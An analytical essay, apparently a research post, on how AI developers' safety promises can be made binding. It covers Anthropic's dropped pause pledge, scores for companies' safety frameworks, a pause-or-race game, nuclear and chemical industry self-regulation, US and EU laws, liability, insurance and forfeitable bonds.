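Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement of the new version that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish. It also cited slow government action and safeguards that no company could put in place alone. A RAND report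 had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A promise that imposes these consequences for admitting danger can make a company's safety reports less honest.

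The collective action problem is real, but it was foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind, and acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Withdrawing the promise was more honest than ignoring it at the threshold, but it meant that the pledge did not bind the company in the situation for which people valued it most.

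### Reports and graded goals

Anthropic replaced the pledge partly with promises to explain itself. It now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that adds significant risk. The report must explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors.

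Anthropic can keep these promises even when a model is dangerous, as long as it admits the danger. It therefore has less incentive to hide evidence of danger, but it can also release a model despite that evidence.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to develop an internal method for getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, though the company chose the comparison and judged the result itself.

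Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic decides it has crossed the threshold for AI-driven research, which the company and METR disagreed about in November. Declaring the threshold crossed can therefore make outside review compulsory, so the new policy keeps a milder version of the old incentive not to declare it. Since April 2026, however, the trust has been able to request a review itself, and it must approve the reviewers.

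Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", but they came to view it more favourably. They thought a pause would have alarmed the public and perhaps prompted governments to act, whereas a report that admits unacceptable risk and defends the release anyway would not. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and would rather it be open about its limits than make a promise it would not keep. They also argued that Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, without waiting for rivals.

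Their verdict depends on how likely the old pledge was to lead to a pause. Readers who thought a pause was fairly likely lost much more in February than readers who thought the pledge was empty. Williams and Freund note that many people had understood the pledge as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety accused the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement* of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its safety reputation to court investors and employees. Its signatories include Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on contracts. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length, but it fits the 2025 footnote better. The complaint about reputation is harder to dismiss,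 because employees who joined because of the pledge could not undo that decision when the company withdrew it.

Twelve days later, Anthropic announced a delay that no pledge had required. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The decision is evidence against the view that Anthropic would never slow down voluntarily. But one commenter asked whether the company might be using the time and computing power for later stages of training on models it had already begun. Outsiders can't tell, and Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress to resume.

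The delay may also have cost the company little. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough were also circulating, so the rise does not show how investors valued the delay.

### What twelve companies have promised

By one measure, Anthropic's old policy was the strongest in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could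 close much of the gap to a full score with practices already in their peers' frameworks.

The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the result does not cover the February rewrite. They scored only what companies had written and did not check whether the companies followed it or whether the promised procedures were any good. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

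Wording had a large effect on the scores. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make a breach almost impossible to prove, earned lower marks than firm commitments. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Some companies did not keep even clear promises. Six, including the French developer Mistral, had not published frameworks, though they had agreed to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Elon Musk's xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. Grok 4 exceeded thresholds in the company's draft framework on hacking tests, and the final version of the framework, published the following month, omitted them. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. Stelling and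 colleagues argue that companies should log and justify such changes, because outsiders otherwise can't tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

### When a promise depends on a rival

Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, and the other faces the same values.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4 | 0 |
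| Developer races | 5 | 1 |

A developer gets 1 more by racing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 4 if both paused.

Suppose a developer that races while its rival pauses incurs a penalty of 2. Racing alone is then worth 3, less than the 4 from a mutual pause, so neither developer wants to break the pause. But if the rival races, a developer still gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing, so mutual racing is also stable. The better choice therefore depends on p, the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so a developer should pause only if p is at least one half.

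If outsiders have only a 60% chance of proving that a developer raced alone, the expected penalty falls from 2 to 1.2. The developer then needs to be about 83% confident that its rival will pause. Verification supports a pause by raising the expected penalty for cheating and by giving each side more reason to trust the other.

Anthropic's current policy contains conditional promises like these. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model, it will delay its own work until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their protections, delaying its work if necessary.

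Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival. Suppose Anthropic has three competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong protections. The chance that all three have them is only 51%, and even if they did, Anthropic would still need strong evidence of that. If every developer made the same promise, they might all be willing to pause but keep racing while they waited for proof of the others' protections.

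Such proof is hard to get. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development and compared the idea to controls on nuclear weapons, but conceded that training runs are "far easier to conceal", according to *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). This suggests that preventing cheating would probably require checks by rival laboratories.

A penalty on all racing would remove the need for trust. If the penalty lowers the payoff from racing by 2 whatever the rival does, racing is worth 3 against a developer that pauses and −1 against one that races. Pausing is better in both cases. Companies cannot impose such a penalty on rivals that refuse to join an agreement, but a government can impose it on every developer in its jurisdiction.

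In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Like OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act, these proposals could reflect a fear of losing ground by acting alone or a wish for credit at little risk.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

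After disasters, two American industries set up systems of self-regulation with very different penalties. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution. For many years, it had neither independent inspections nor serious penalties for members that ignored the codes.

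Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They found that companies with worse pollution for their sector were more likely to join, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. Dirty companies apparently benefited from the programme's good reputation without earning it. Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so the slower improvement may partly reflect other differences between members and non-members. Still, the results do not support the hope that a shared promise and peer pressure would be enough.

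The nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include staff from other power companies, regularly inspect and grade every American nuclear plant. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, who can see which of their peers is putting the rest at risk. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

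INPO has a powerful regulator behind it. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without lasting improvement. After the shutdown, INPO sent a severe assessment to the company's leaders, and the chief executive and president soon left. Peer pressure was much more effective once the regulator had acted.

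Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one nuclear company could turn the public against all of them. The companies also share some of the financial risk. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, American law can require every reactor operator to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a direct reason to care how well the others run their plants.

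The American nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly after 1979. But regulators also tightened their rules, and plants gained experience, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement INPO caused.

AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are few leading developers, and they share a reputation. But most power companies in INPO's early years had local monopolies, so they could show each other their methods without losing customers. AI developers would be showing their methods to direct competitors. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, and a similar body for AI might make companies safer while giving the public little evidence of it. It would probably also need a regulator able to stop a developer that ignored its findings.

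### Laws that enforce a company's word

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

The fine is small compared with the sums at stake. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public. If a company gained $100 million by breaking a promise to pause, a single fine of $1 million would not deter it, even if the state were certain to prove the breach. The law may still have some force, because an official finding would damage the company's reputation and could help people who sue it.

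New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its main requirements are scheduled to take effect in January 2027.

European penalties can be much larger. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum is €600 million. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. These criteria set a minimum for what a signatory must promise. Without such a minimum, a law that only enforces a company's own commitments gives it a reason to make weak ones.

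The US Congress has yet to pass a comparable law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with bipartisan support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a plan for independent audits, incident reports and uniform national standards. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

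Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored the original, has since introduced a revised version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte had not formally joined it as of 4 December. The revised bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. It would not override stronger state laws, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

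Two newer proposals go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. Either could add the penalty that the pause game lacks, one that applies to every domestic developer whether or not its rivals have kept their word. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

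The White House task force on superintelligence has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This sets a date for a promise that was vague in September's White House Accord, though hiring an auditor does not oblige a company to act on the findings.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against companies that deceive consumers. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The investigation is not a finding that either company broke the law.

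The FTC's power to act against deception is better suited to false statements about the present than to broken plans. If a company knowingly tells customers that a safeguard is running when it isn't, the FTC can compare the statement with the company's records. It is much harder to accuse a company of deception if it sincerely promises to pause and later withdraws the promise in public.

The FTC also often penalizes companies in two stages. It first obtains an order against a company and can then seek large fines if the company violates it. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. A much more expensive settlement followed in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had broken its commitments under the resulting order.

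### Liability, insurance and bonds

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer whether or not the developer promised anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that new regulation should not weaken this liability and that compliance with safety laws should not protect a careless company from claims. Amodei adds that liability alone would not ensure safety, and Mowshowitz agrees. The SAFE AI Act would go further than ordinary negligence law by holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

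Liability does little to enforce a promise when breaking it causes no visible harm. For example, a developer that skips a promised pause owes no damages if nothing happens to go wrong.

An insurer could enforce promises earlier by making them conditions of cover. A developer that switched off the monitoring it had promised would then lose its cover before anything went wrong. The insurer would need a way to check that promises were being kept, and developers would need to value the cover enough to accept inspection. INPO's connection with insurance meets both requirements because inspectors visit the plants and operators need the cover.

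A forfeitable bond is the closest modern equivalent of Williamson's hostage. The developer gives money to a neutral holder and loses it if an independent judge finds that it broke a specified promise. In the earlier example, where the developer gains 60 by breaking the promise and outsiders have a 30% chance of proving it, the bond has to be at least 200.

Such a bond costs money even for a developer that keeps its word. If the developer could earn 10 percentage points more a year by investing the 200 in its business, the bond costs it 20 a year. If the judge has a 5% chance each year of wrongly finding a breach, the expected loss is another 10. Clear conditions reduce this second cost. Forfeited money also should not go to a competitor or the judge, since either would then profit from a finding of breach.

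American coal companies already post bonds of this sort. Since 1977, federal law has required them to guarantee, before they mine, the cost of restoring the land. But some states let large companies rely on their own financial strength instead of setting aside money or buying a guarantee. Several of those companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, leaving states worried that taxpayers would have to pay for the clean-up. An AI developer's bond would be similarly weak if it consisted of the company's own shares, which could collapse in value after the failure the bond was meant to prevent.

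### Whether penalties lead companies to promise less

Suppose a promise would earn a developer trust worth 30, and it sees a 20% chance that the promise will become too burdensome to keep. If the penalty for breaking it is 100 and a breach is certain to come out, the expected penalty is 20, so the developer makes the promise. If the penalty is 200, the expected penalty is 40, so it doesn't. A more dependable developer, with only a 5% chance of breaking the promise, would still make it at a penalty of 200, because its expected penalty is only 10.

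If the two kinds of developer are equally common, developers keep 87.5% of their promises under the smaller penalty and 95% under the larger one. The larger penalty makes each promise more trustworthy, but the public hears half as many, because the less dependable developers no longer make promises that they would have kept four times out of five.

The evidence that this is happening in AI is suggestive at best. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and $1 million fines seem too small to explain the decision. Anthropic's use of a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework, is more telling. Stelling and colleagues judged this framework less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy. Lawyers would probably advise any company to keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that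 a state can enforce.

Companies may also promise less because their peers do. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding Risk Reports like Anthropic's. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to competitors. If each company needs only to be as safe as the others, they can all lower their standards without breaking a promise.

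Lawmakers can limit this effect by setting a minimum that applies even to companies that promise nothing, as Europe's code does for its signatories. They can also punish hidden breaches more severely than open revisions, so that companies are not afraid to make ambitious promises in good faith. But a promise that a company can revise at any moment is worth little when it matters most. Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

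A compulsory notice period would make safety promises harder to escape. If a developer had pledged to pause at a given threshold, and had to give six months' notice before withdrawing that pledge, it could not drop the pledge on reaching the threshold. Employees, customers and regulators would have time to respond, and competitors would have less reason to fear a sudden change. The developer could still withdraw a promise that had become unreasonable, so it would have less reason to avoid making promises.
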